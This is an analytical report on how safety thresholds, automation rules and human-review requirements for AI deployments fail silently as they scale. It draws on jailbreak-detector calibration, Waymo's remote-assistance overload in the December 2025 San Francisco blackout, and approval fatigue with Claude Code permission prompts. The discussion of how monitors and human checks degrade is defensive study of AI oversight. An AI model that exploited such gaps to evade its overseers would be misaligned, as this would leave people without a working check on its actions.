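# Safety policies that silently become wrong as an AI deployment grows

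## How a safety rule comes to depend on the size and users of a deployment

An organisation that deploys an AI system usually has a safety policy that sets out what the system may do alone and when a person has to check it. Organisations write most of these rules for a pilot, a small early deployment on which they test the policy and choose its settings. The settings often stay the same as the deployment grows, so a rule that suited the pilot can end up protecting nobody, even though neither the rule nor the model has changed. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), for instance, that it introduced its remote confirmation checks during early deployment and is now refining them "to match our current scale".

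### Three kinds of policy, and how a pilot sets them

An automation rule states which cases a system may decide or act on without a person. For example, a shop might let its refund assistant pay out anything under $50 by itself. A threshold is the score or criterion above which a system flags, blocks, escalates or reports a case. An email filter, for instance, scores how much each message resembles spam and sends those above a certain score to the junk folder. A review requirement obliges a person to check or approve certain outputs or actions, as when a pharmacist must check every prescription that a dispensing robot has filled. Many deployments combine the three, using a threshold to pick the cases that go to reviewers and an automation rule to cover the rest.

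Setting a threshold is fairly mechanical. The team collects a sample of harmless cases (the calibration sample), has the detector score each one, and decides what share of false alarms it can live with. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, write the procedure for detectors of "jailbreaks", prompts that try to talk a model out of its safety training, as

τ = Q₁₋α { s(x) : x in C }

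Here s(x) is the detector's score for prompt x, C is the calibration sample, α is the tolerated share of false alarms, and Q₁₋α is the score that only a share α of the sample exceeds. If C contains 200 harmless prompts and α is 5%, ten of them score above the threshold τ. C is the formula's only information about future users, so the threshold is right for them to the extent that their prompts resemble those in C.

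The other two kinds of policy involve more judgement, but they depend just as much on the conditions of the pilot. A review requirement is based on how many cases arrive and how long each one takes, and the $50 refund limit is based on the losses the shop can bear. With that limit, the assistant can give away at most $5,000 a day if it makes 100 refunds, but $500,000 if it makes 10,000. Each of these policies rests on operating assumptions, which are facts about volume, users, the system or the reviewers that must hold for the policy to work. They hold during the pilot, so nobody has much reason to write them down.

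### Five kinds of growth

A deployment can grow in several ways, and different kinds of growth break different policies. The simplest kind is more cases of the same type. The proportions stay the same while the counts rise, which is mainly a problem for the people checking the cases. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports practitioners' views from three workshops that NIST, the US standards agency, held in 2025. It lists sustaining human monitoring as a deployment adds users and locations as one of the barriers.

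A deployment's users can also change. The new users may write differently from the pilot's users, a larger or smaller share of them may intend harm, and the same mistake may hurt them more. One workshop participant wanted to know whether the people using a system were children, doctors or carers for the elderly, because that "changes the stakes".

Existing users can find new uses for a deployment. For example, customers who came for refunds start asking the refund assistant whether a recalled baby food is safe, and the $50 limit has no bearing on the answer.

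Longer use by each person is easier to overlook, because the number of users and their tasks can stay the same. Suppose a safeguard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting a harmful reply through on each message, independently of the others. The chance that a person receives at least one harmful reply rises from about 1% over a ten-message trial to about 86% over a year in which they send 2,000 messages. People also change as they keep using a system. A participant at the NIST workshops called this "interpretive drift" and asked how anyone could document it.

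Lastly, many copies of a system may meet the same event at once. If a thousand copies of a software agent each ask a person for help about once a day, a small team can handle the roughly 40 requests an hour. But if a payment service that all the copies depend on goes down, a thousand requests arrive within minutes. The team was staffed for the average hour, which is sensible only if the copies run into trouble independently.

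### Drift, and growth without drift

Statisticians have terms for some of these changes. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review of the field, defines drift as a change over time in the joint probability P(X, Y), where X is what a system can observe about a case and Y is what the case really is, such as harmful or harmless. This probability is the product of P(X), how often each kind of input occurs, and P(Y|X), how likely an input of that kind is to be harmful. Either or both of these factors can change.

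*Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (2020) distinguishes three kinds of change in card fraud data. Covariate shift occurs when shoppers buy different things as the seasons change but thieves carry on as before, so the inputs change but their relation to fraud does not. Prior probability shift occurs when fraud becomes a larger or smaller share of all purchases. In the third kind, thieves change their methods, so a purchase that used to look innocent now suggests fraud, and the relation between input and outcome has changed. Some writers use "concept drift" only for this third kind, while others use it for any change in P(X, Y).

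P(X, Y) does not include the number of cases, so a deployment can grow a hundredfold without any drift. Statistical tests for drift would then find nothing wrong, even if the reviewers had more cases than they could handle. Drift can also make a threshold wrong in a deployment that has not grown. When a policy fails after a period of growth, it takes some work to tell whether growth or drift was responsible.

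### A worked example

A hypothetical detector catches 90% of harmful cases and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and these rates never change. In the pilot, it screens 1,000 cases a day, of which 2% are harmful. Later it screens 100,000 a day, of which only 0.2% are harmful because most of the new users make ordinary requests. A reviewer can check 60 flagged cases a day.

| Per day | Pilot | Larger deployment |
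|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Harmful cases | 20 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 18 | 180 |
| False alarms | about 10 | 998 |
| All flags | about 28 | about 1,178 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 65% | 15% |
| Harmful cases missed | 2 | 20 |
| Reviewers needed | 1 | 20 |

Three quantities describe what happened. The base rate is the share of all cases that are of the kind the safeguard is looking for, and it fell from 2% to 0.2%. The miss rate, the share of truly harmful cases that the safeguard lets through, stayed at 10%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly of the kind sought, and it fell from 65% to 15%. With b for the base rate, s for the share of harmful cases caught and f for the share of harmless cases wrongly flagged,

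precision = s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b))

so precision moves with b even when s and f stand still. Doctors know the effect well, under the name of positive predictive value. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* gives the case of a test that catches 90% of the sick and clears 80% of the healthy. Where half the population has the condition, 82% of positive results are right. Where 5% has it, 19% are.

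In the invented deployment, the number of cases rose and the base rate fell at the same time, but the two changes had different effects. With a hundred times the cases and the old base rate, precision would have stayed at 65%, but the system would have produced 2,780 flags and 200 misses a day, with enough work for 47 reviewers. With the new base rate and the old volume, precision would have dropped to 15%, with only a dozen flags a day and one miss every five days. The extra work and extra misses therefore come from volume, while the loss of precision comes entirely from the change in who is using the system. The lower base rate also reduced the number of reviewers the organisation had to hire.

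Twenty reviewers is also a bare minimum. A review desk is a queue, so the wait depends on the ratio of flags arriving to review capacity, the number of flags all the reviewers together can clear. In the pilot that ratio was under a half. Twenty people can clear 1,200 flags a day and 1,178 arrive, so 2% more flags would use up the slack. Once the ratio reaches 1, the expected wait grows without limit. For this reason, *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, ties the choice of escalation rule to the staffing behind it. It also sets a stricter condition, that reviewers should answer while someone can still undo the action.

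Suppose the organisation keeps its one reviewer. Clearing every flag in an eight-hour day would leave 24 seconds for each, compared with eight minutes at the pilot's pace. If the reviewer keeps to 60 careful checks, picked at random, about nine of them will be harmful cases. The other 1,118 flags fall to a default that may never have mattered in the pilot. If unreviewed cases go ahead, 191 of the 200 harmful ones get through, so the policy stops fewer than 5% of harmful cases even though the detector catches 90%. If unreviewed cases stay blocked, as *SARC* requires when no operator can respond in time, nearly 950 harmless ones a day are blocked too. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output in fields where errors have serious consequences, describes the first situation well: review "becomes nominal" once volume persistently exceeds capacity.

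A threshold that responds to the queue would help, up to a point. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, modelled a system that sends its riskier cases to a fixed team of experts. They proved that total losses from error and delay are lowest when the threshold rises as the backlog grows, so that the system handles more cases alone, and falls when the model becomes less reliable. But an unreliable model sends people more work just when they have least room for it, and beyond a certain combination of volume and drift, no threshold can both keep the system safe and stop the queue from growing without limit. This is a mathematical result that assumes the losses from error and delay are known, whereas a real team would have to estimate them.

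Reviewers may also get worse at spotting harm, regardless of their workload. They see only flagged cases, so the share of those cases that are harmful equals the detector's precision, which has just fallen from 65% to 15%. People tend to miss more of what they are searching for when it is rare. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, the first experiment on this found that viewers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The effect also appears in radiologists. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, then had six radiologists read all 100 in a single session, where cancer was common. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in everyday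 work than in that session. Both studies used images and targets much rarer than 15%, so they suggest that the reviewers in this invented example would miss more harmful cases, but not how many more.

The discussion so far has assumed that the detector's error rates stay fixed, which favors the detector. The medical rule that these rates do not depend on the base rate holds only where settings and populations are similar, and growth often changes both. Google's breast-screening system did well on 115,973 past mammograms from five services of Britain's National Health Service. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers then ran the system on 9,266 live cases at twelve sites, without letting it affect care, they had to recalibrate the threshold because the data had shifted.

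The jailbreak detectors show how large such an error can be. Tehabsim and colleagues set one detector's threshold for 5% false alarms on a curated set of harmless instructions. On harmless prompts from real users, the rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, or 2.3 to 5.4 times the intended rate, depending on which of four language models the detector was guarding. The whole effect came from calibrating on prompts unlike those real users send, not from growth, but a pilot with hand-picked users runs the same risk. If the invented detector's 1% rate rose by the same multiples, the larger deployment would need between 42 and 93 reviewers instead of 20.

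### What an uneventful pilot can establish

Pilots also serve to find out whether something terrible ever happens, and the usual result is that it does not. How much comfort to take from that depends on the number of trials. Suppose the event has probability p in each case and the cases are independent. The chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that an empty record leaves reasonably open, set this chance to 5% and solve:

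(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three: after n trials without an event, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n. Drug safety specialists use it to estimate an upper limit on the rate of side effects that never appeared in a clinical trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

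The invented pilot handles 3,000 cases in three days. If none of them ended in disaster, the upper bound on the disaster rate is 1 in 1,000. That allows for up to one disaster a day at the pilot's volume, and up to 100 a day at 100,000 cases a day. The true rate may be zero, but the team cannot tell from the pilot whether it is zero or 1 in 1,000. To lower the bound to one disaster a day at the larger volume, the team would need 300,000 cases without a disaster, or 300 days of piloting.

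Even this bound holds only if somebody would have noticed the event. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. The bound applies to the larger deployment only if the new cases resemble the old ones.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to forecast the risk of dangerous answers in a large deployment from a small test, even when the test produced none. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt it refused in testing still has some probability pᵢ of drawing a dangerous answer. Over n prompts, the chance of at least one such answer is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which rises as prompts accumulate even if the users and the model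 stay the same. The researchers estimated these probabilities on a small set of prompts, fitted a line to the ten highest after a transformation, and extended it to larger volumes. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

That is much better than "somewhere between zero and 3/n", though a factor of ten either way would make a large difference to anyone planning a review team. The method also assumes that prompts in deployment come from the same distribution as prompts in testing, so it accounts for a larger number of cases but not for different users or new uses.

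### Why nobody notices

A failure is silent if it produces no error or alarm, so the system appears to work. The invented deployment fails this way. Its managers built their dashboard for the pilot, when it made sense to track the share of test cases that the detector catches, its false-alarm rate, and the number of checks each reviewer completes. At 100,000 cases a day, these figures are still 90%, 1% and 60. Overall accuracy, the share of all cases that the detector classifies correctly, has risen slightly, from 98.8% to 99.0%, because a larger part of the traffic is harmless and the detector classifies harmless cases most accurately.

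Problems can come from quantities that nobody needed to watch in the pilot, such as the age of the oldest unreviewed flag. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use the term "oversight saturation" for when reviewers face more than they can properly examine, and warn that it can set in long before any particular failure slips past them. Counting completed reviews will not reveal it, since tired reviewers who approve everything complete many reviews. Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations also track how long reviewers spend on each case and how many deliberately planted errors they catch.

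Missed cases are even harder to see, because finding one means examining cases that the detector passed as harmless. Rao and colleagues note that correct labels for live cases often arrive late, cost a lot or never come at all. Participants at the NIST workshops also raised the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are available. The invented organisation could search elsewhere by having one reviewer spend every day on unflagged cases. In the pilot, where about one unflagged case in 490 was harmful, that reviewer would have found a miss roughly every eight working days. In the larger deployment, where about one in 4,900 is harmful, the same reviewer working at the same pace would find one every 82 working days, while 20 more went undetected each day.

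## Waymo's remote confirmation checks in the San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened traffic lights across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis sent so many requests for human confirmation that the remote staff fell behind, and cars waited at intersections for answers. The same confirmation checks had worked in smaller power cuts.

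### What the cars were waiting for

Waymo's software always drives the car, but it can send a request to a remote assistance agent when a situation is ambiguous. The agent replies with advice, which the software may follow or reject, and then returns to a shared pool to take the next request from any car. The software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop and sometimes requests confirmation that it is safe to go. Three days after the blackout, Waymo said it had introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution during our early deployment".

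Waymo's cars waited by default until an agent answered. That was reasonable while answers came within seconds, since a short pause at a dark intersection does little harm. By contrast, Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told US Senator Edward Markey that if nobody answers a truck's request, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo's cars can also pull over if they lose their connection, but a car whose request is stuck in a long queue is still connected, so that fallback doesn't apply.

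The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith thinks engineering standards should set minimum requirements for how and where an automated car may stop. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith writes that a car that simply pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in a lower class of automation than robotaxi companies claim.

### The afternoon and evening of 20 December

The power cut began at 1:09 pm and peaked two hours later, with about 130,000 customers affected, according to Smart Cities Dive. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) reported that some traffic lights had failed as early as noon, and that its cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. Around 3 pm, it began calling cars back because its own facilities had lost power. Around 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose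 well above the usual number, and answers slowed. Waymo suspended the service at 5:55 pm and began parking its cars or bringing them in.

The city's records show trouble earlier than that. At about 2:20 pm, firefighters arriving at the burning substation found a Waymo blocking traffic and had to move it to let more crews through, according to SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). An ambulance that set out at 5:14 pm encountered a disabled Waymo on its route and arrived 40 minutes late. At 5:43 pm, a dispatcher called Waymo about another car that was blocking a fire crew, and ten minutes later a dispatcher was still on hold.

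Between about 3 pm and 8 pm, the city's 911 dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services. The calls took 2 hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted the company himself. Waymo later attributed the slow hotline to the same surge in requests from cars, according to a hearing summary by SFCTA, the county transportation authority.

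Problems continued after Waymo suspended the service, when the cars it had called back still had to get through the dark streets. SFMTA counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Incidents peaked between 6 and 8 pm.

### Counting the stoppages

Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reports that in January Waymo refused to tell the state regulator how many cars had stalled, calling the information a trade secret. Three weeks later, Waymo disclosed that 829 cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a stoppage, in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo also reported that its cars crossed more than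 7,000 dark traffic signals that day.

Some accounts report the number of stops as the number of cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) refers to more than 1,500 robotaxis, and SFCTA makes the same error. The Voice of San Francisco correctly puts the number of cars at just over 800, so some must have stalled more than once.

The number of stops is also a poor measure of how long the queue was. Waymo pointed out that the number includes ordinary delays, such as a car waiting to merge into heavy traffic. The company told KQED that its roadside crews or tow trucks had to retrieve 62 cars, and that first responders moved two. The city documented at least four times when first responders moved cars, and believes it missed many more because its staff had more urgent work than keeping records.

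### A queue with assumed numbers

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (February 2026) says that about 70 remote agents are on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. KQED reported that Waymo employs 70 agents, but keeping 70 on duty around the clock takes several times that many people. Waymo has not published how often its cars send requests, so any calculation has to assume a rate.

Suppose each request takes an agent 30 seconds, so 70 agents can answer 140 a minute. On an ordinary day, each of the fleet's 3,000 cars sends one request an hour. That makes 50 requests a minute, which keeps the agents busy about a third of the time. If a blackout affects 800 cars and each sends a request every five minutes, those cars send 160 requests a minute. The other 2,200 still send about 37, so the total rises to about 197 a minute, more than the agents can answer.

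If requests kept arriving at that rate, the backlog would grow by 57 a minute without limit. But a waiting car sends no new request, so the queue limits itself. Let W be the wait, in minutes, that the queue adds to each request. A car in the blackout then sends one request every 5 + W minutes, and a car elsewhere sends one every 60 + W. The wait settles at the point where requests arrive as fast as the agents can answer them:

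800/(5 + W) + 2,200/(60 + W) = 140

This gives a W of about 2.6 minutes. At any moment, about 275 of the 800 cars would be waiting in the queue. If the agents take requests in order of arrival, about 90 cars in places where the power is on would also be waiting.

The real overload must have been smaller or shorter, because this example produces more than 6,000 waits of over two minutes in a single hour, and Waymo's cars crossed only about 7,000 dark signals that whole day. Even if every crossing had needed a check, 7,000 checks spread evenly over five hours come to 23 a minute, which 70 agents working at the assumed speed could easily handle. Since a backlog did form, the requests probably came in bursts or took longer than 30 seconds to answer. Fewer agents may also have been free, because the 70 include a team that handles collisions and emergency services. Waymo hasn't said how many agents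 were working that day.

Bad queue management could have had the same effect. Photographs from that night show robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, and Smith notes that agents may need to free particular cars first. An agent who answers the second car in a line can't free it until the first one moves. Smith speculates that Waymo's system for sorting and assigning requests was inadequate, which can make delays grow beyond what a shortage of agents would cause.

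### Why the average ratio looked safe

With 3,000 cars and 70 agents, there are about 43 cars per agent. This ratio is a good guide to staffing as long as cars run into trouble independently. If an average minute brings 50 requests, the standard deviation is √50, or about 7, so even a very busy minute brings only about 70, and 140 would practically never happen. A larger fleet makes the ratio look even safer, because random fluctuations shrink relative to the average. In a blackout the ratio stays the same, but demand depends on how many cars are in the affected area.

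Under the same assumptions, a backlog forms only when an outage affects about 500 cars. An outage that affects 300 produces 105 requests a minute, and hardly anyone waits. This fits Waymo's statement that its checks were effective in smaller outages. Each of those outages would have looked like evidence that the policy was sound, even if the agents were using three quarters of their capacity.

It is less clear that growth caused the delays. If every number in the example were divided by ten, so that 7 agents served 300 cars and a blackout caught 80 of them, the wait would still be about 2.6 minutes, but about 28 cars would be in the queue instead of 275, which would disrupt a city much less. Growth lengthens the wait only if the staff grows more slowly than the fleet, and Waymo has not published the staffing figures from its early deployment that would show whether this happened. The power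 cut was also larger than those the checks had handled before, which may be enough to explain the delays, although growth almost certainly made the consequences worse.

### Dropping the check or hiring more people

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of requests. It can now mark a region as blacked out. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, told city supervisors in March that cars at dark lights in a regionwide outage need not contact remote assistance (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). In the example, this would bring demand back to about 50 requests a minute, no matter how many cars the blackout caught. To keep up by staffing alone, Waymo would need 99 agents on duty instead of 70, or 172 if the blackout caught 1,600 cars. Most of the extra agents would have nothing to do on an ordinary day.

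However, the remedy removes a human check when the streets are unusually chaotic, so safety depends on how well the software judges dark intersections alone. The 7,000 crossings don't fully test this, because agents confirmed some of them. Even if the software had made all 7,000 alone and without a crash, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the crash rate at about 1 in 2,300, or about three crashes in another blackout of the same size. The human check may have added little safety by that evening, though, since people who approve many similar requests in a row tend to look less closely.

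The remedy also works only for a power cut that Waymo has recognised and marked on its map. Extra agents could also help in a flood or an evacuation, if the cars can still contact them.

Waymo could also have taken its cars off the road sooner. Philip Koopman, a professor emeritus at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault, and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars had trouble. Waymo said at the March hearing that it had not suspended service sooner because it wanted passengers already on the road to reach their destinations. Zoox, a rival owned by Amazon, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are in real time and offers fewer robotaxis when necessary. This works whatever the cause of the surge.

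Waymo has since added an internal alert that goes off when requests about dead traffic lights surge, a simple example of what safety engineers call a safety performance indicator. On 20 December, 55 minutes passed between the start of the surge and the suspension, so an early alert could have helped if somebody had acted on it.

### Waymo's defence

Waymo's defence rests partly on its crash record. In its letter to Markey, the company reported that in 127 million miles its cars had 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers in the same areas. It puts the reduction in San Francisco at 88%. If those figures are right, the problems on one evening do not outweigh that benefit. But the figures mostly describe ordinary driving, and they do not count delays to ambulances.

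Jain also told the supervisors that Waymo analyses demand in detail and can add agents to match. When they objected that about half the agents work in the Philippines, he replied that this had made no difference in the blackout. He is probably right, because a signal to the Philippines takes only about a tenth of a second longer than one to a US centre, which hardly matters when a car has been waiting for minutes.

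Flexible staffing is a weaker argument, because Waymo plans it around forecasts of demand by city and time of day. The letter to Markey adds that software improvements keep reducing requests per mile, and that staffing will change to match. If ordinary requests fell by half, to one per car every two hours, and Waymo cut the agents on duty from 70 to 35, the agents would be as busy as before on a normal day. But if each car in a blackout still sent a request every five minutes, the wait would rise from 2.6 minutes to about ten. Better software could therefore make the next emergency worse if staffing follows average demand.

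Waymo says it has improved its staffing for major incidents since December. At the hearing, its incident response manager, Sam Cooper, could not say how many people it had hired for this.

### Permits tied to fleet size, and a 30-second rule

Koopman and Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher at George Mason University, want operators whose fleets pass a certain size to meet an extra permit requirement by showing that they can handle large-scale failures, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. SFMTA made a similar proposal to the state regulator, asking for emergency plans suited to the size of each fleet. Companies would test the plans with the city and update them when they add cars or expand their service area.

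Fleet size is a practical trigger for re-evaluating a policy because it is easy to measure and hard to dispute. But it is only a rough measure of risk, because a blackout in one city threatens a fleet of 1,000 cars much more if they are all in that city than if they are spread over ten cities. Comparing the number of cars a single event can affect with the number of requests the company can answer at short notice would give a closer measure of the actual risk.

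Waymo told the regulator that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that the new rules should address. It also opposed a requirement to submit a new attestation whenever an operator changes its operating conditions in a way that materially affects its passenger safety plan. Waymo argued that the requirement made sense for new operators, but that established ones had already proved their cars on the road. But Waymo's experience with its confirmation checks before December came from smaller outages.

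California's AB 1777, enacted in 2024, requires operators from July 2026 to staff a hotline where first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds, KQED reported. Bilal Mahmood, the supervisor who called the March hearing, said there was a "massive" gap between 30 seconds and the 50 minutes he had just heard about.

Such a rule would have saved the dispatchers most of their time on hold, but it would not necessarily have gotten the cars moved. In the ambulance case, city staff asked Waymo to remove the car at 5:28 pm and called again at 5:55 pm to ask when a crew would come. The 30-second limit applies to calls from first responders, so a car at a dark intersection could still wait much longer for an answer to its own request.

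The hotline had also failed six months before the blackout. On 8 June 2025, dispatchers made five calls totaling 38 minutes without getting an effective response, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text message from the mayor. That failure gave reason to ask whether the company had enough people for an emergency.

### What the companies kept to themselves

Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies about their remote staff. According to its report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, all seven refused to disclose how often these workers step in, and no federal standards govern the work. Waymo argued that competitors could use such figures to follow its engineering progress. It also declined to give its ratio of operators to vehicles, although the same letter includes the figures needed to calculate the overall average, 70 agents and 3,000 cars.

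Waymo has not released more useful figures. It would not tell the supervisors how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic, or when it would have more capacity to respond. The city also lacks the location and duration of each stop, which it wants for planning emergency routes. Without knowing the number of requests per minute and how long each one waited, nobody outside Waymo can tell whether the fix has left enough spare capacity.

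### The rest of 2026

On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks show near the Golden Gate Bridge. Some ran out of power, and crews had to tow them. Many people nearby lost mobile phone service. In ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026), Koopman said that a car without communications cannot get help, and also that a few dozen remote assistants could not free 100 cars at once. Waymo cited extreme congestion and told Gazetteer SF that unplanned road closures had contributed.

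The fix for dark traffic lights did not help here, and more agents could not have helped a car that had lost its connection. There are no public figures on whether requests piled up that night. The episode shows that many cars in a large fleet can get stuck at the same time for reasons other than a power cut. By then Waymo had nearly 4,000 cars in 15 metropolitan areas, according to Entrepreneur.

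Later that month, Lurie asked the state to make companies prove they are ready for large crowds and unusual traffic before they deploy. "Regulating for typical conditions is no longer enough," he wrote in a letter quoted in KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026). KQED also reported that a federal bill, the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, would require response plans and a round-the-clock hotline for public officials.

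In November, California banned Waymo from its freeways after cars repeatedly entered construction zones (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). That problem was with how the cars drove and was unrelated to remote staffing. A week after the ban took effect, several cars got stuck on flooded San Francisco streets and caused traffic jams, and Waymo paused its service there (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). When more storms approached on 23 November, Waymo pre-emptively stopped all service in the city from 4 am (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*).

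## Permission prompts in Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. Given a task, it reads files, edits them and runs shell commands on the user's computer until it finishes. Originally, the user had to approve every file edit and every shell command, whether the command listed a folder or erased one. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, an Anthropic post from March 2026, calls this default "purposefully conservative". After finding that users approved almost everything, Anthropic made an automatic check the default on its individual and team plans in August.

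Waymo's remote agents serve a whole fleet, so many cars needing help at once can overload them. Each Claude Code user reviews only their own agent, so every new user adds a reviewer, and growth in users alone can't overload the reviewers. An increase in the number of actions per user still can.

### More actions for each person to approve

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, the user gave about four instructions, each of which led to around ten actions and sometimes more than 100. Not all of these needed approval, since some, such as reading a file, change nothing. Users who knew the subject of their task well got about 12 actions from each instruction, compared with five for novices, so the users best able to judge the agent's work had more to review per instruction.

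Over the same months, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while deploying and running software rose from 14% to 21%. Writing and data analysis grew from about 10% to 20%. Outside software, the fastest-growing groups of users were managers, salespeople and lawyers. A bad command can do more damage to a live system than to a draft, and a lawyer is presumably less likely than a programmer to recognise a bad one.

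### What users did with the prompts

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company blames approval fatigue, in which people who see many similar requests stop paying attention to what they approve. Gomes and McPeak of Cursor, a rival coding tool, gave the same reason for launching an automatic reviewer.

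A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who refuses only the dangerous ones will approve 99.99% of them. The rise from 93% to 97% could also mean that newer models make fewer requests that users dislike. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting a task. That suggests they read some of what they approve, but plans are easier to read than commands, come up less often, and give people more reasons to object besides safety.

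Users' settings are better evidence that the policy had weakened. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic found that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which in practice is nearly the same. The share of users with such rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The 97% approval rate excludes all these actions because they never produced a prompt.

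Experienced users seem to rely less on approving each action and more on watching the agent and stepping in when it goes wrong. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic's data from February show that new users automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Watching the agent is a reasonable way to catch a misunderstood task, but a command can delete a database before the user has time to interrupt.

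In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests from coding agents. About 48% said they read them carefully, 21% approved by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

Careful people do not necessarily read the prompts either. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. It was 70% among developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents, compared with 43% among those who did not, and this gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.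 These are self-reports from people who chose to take part, but they give little reason to think that warning users about the risks would be enough.

### A dangerous command in 1,053 sessions

Anthropic tested how well people catch dangerous commands by planting one in each session, so that it knew which command was dangerous. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command.

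The testers rejected the command in 143 of 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier, the model that makes the decisions in auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. From these totals and the number of disagreements, one can work out how the two overlapped:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
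| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both the human check and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands in this study, compared with 937 for the classifier alone, because the testers caught only six of the 116 that the classifier missed.

Testers also did worse in longer sessions, catching about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this compares different people, and those who get through 50 prompts may be people who click faster anyway. Even if longer sessions caused the decline, they would explain few of the misses. At a constant 17%, testers would have stopped about 179 commands, 36 more than they did, and still missed the other 874. Professional testers may have learned to click through prompts long before the study, but these figures do not show that the original rule worked well before heavy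 use made it less effective.

The setting may also have made people look worse than they are. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had little to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. But people who know they are being evaluated often try harder. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the test left out the ambiguous cases where a user's knowledge of what they wanted could matter most. Simon Willison (2026), an independent developer, accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not make them safe, but he noted that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands and asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

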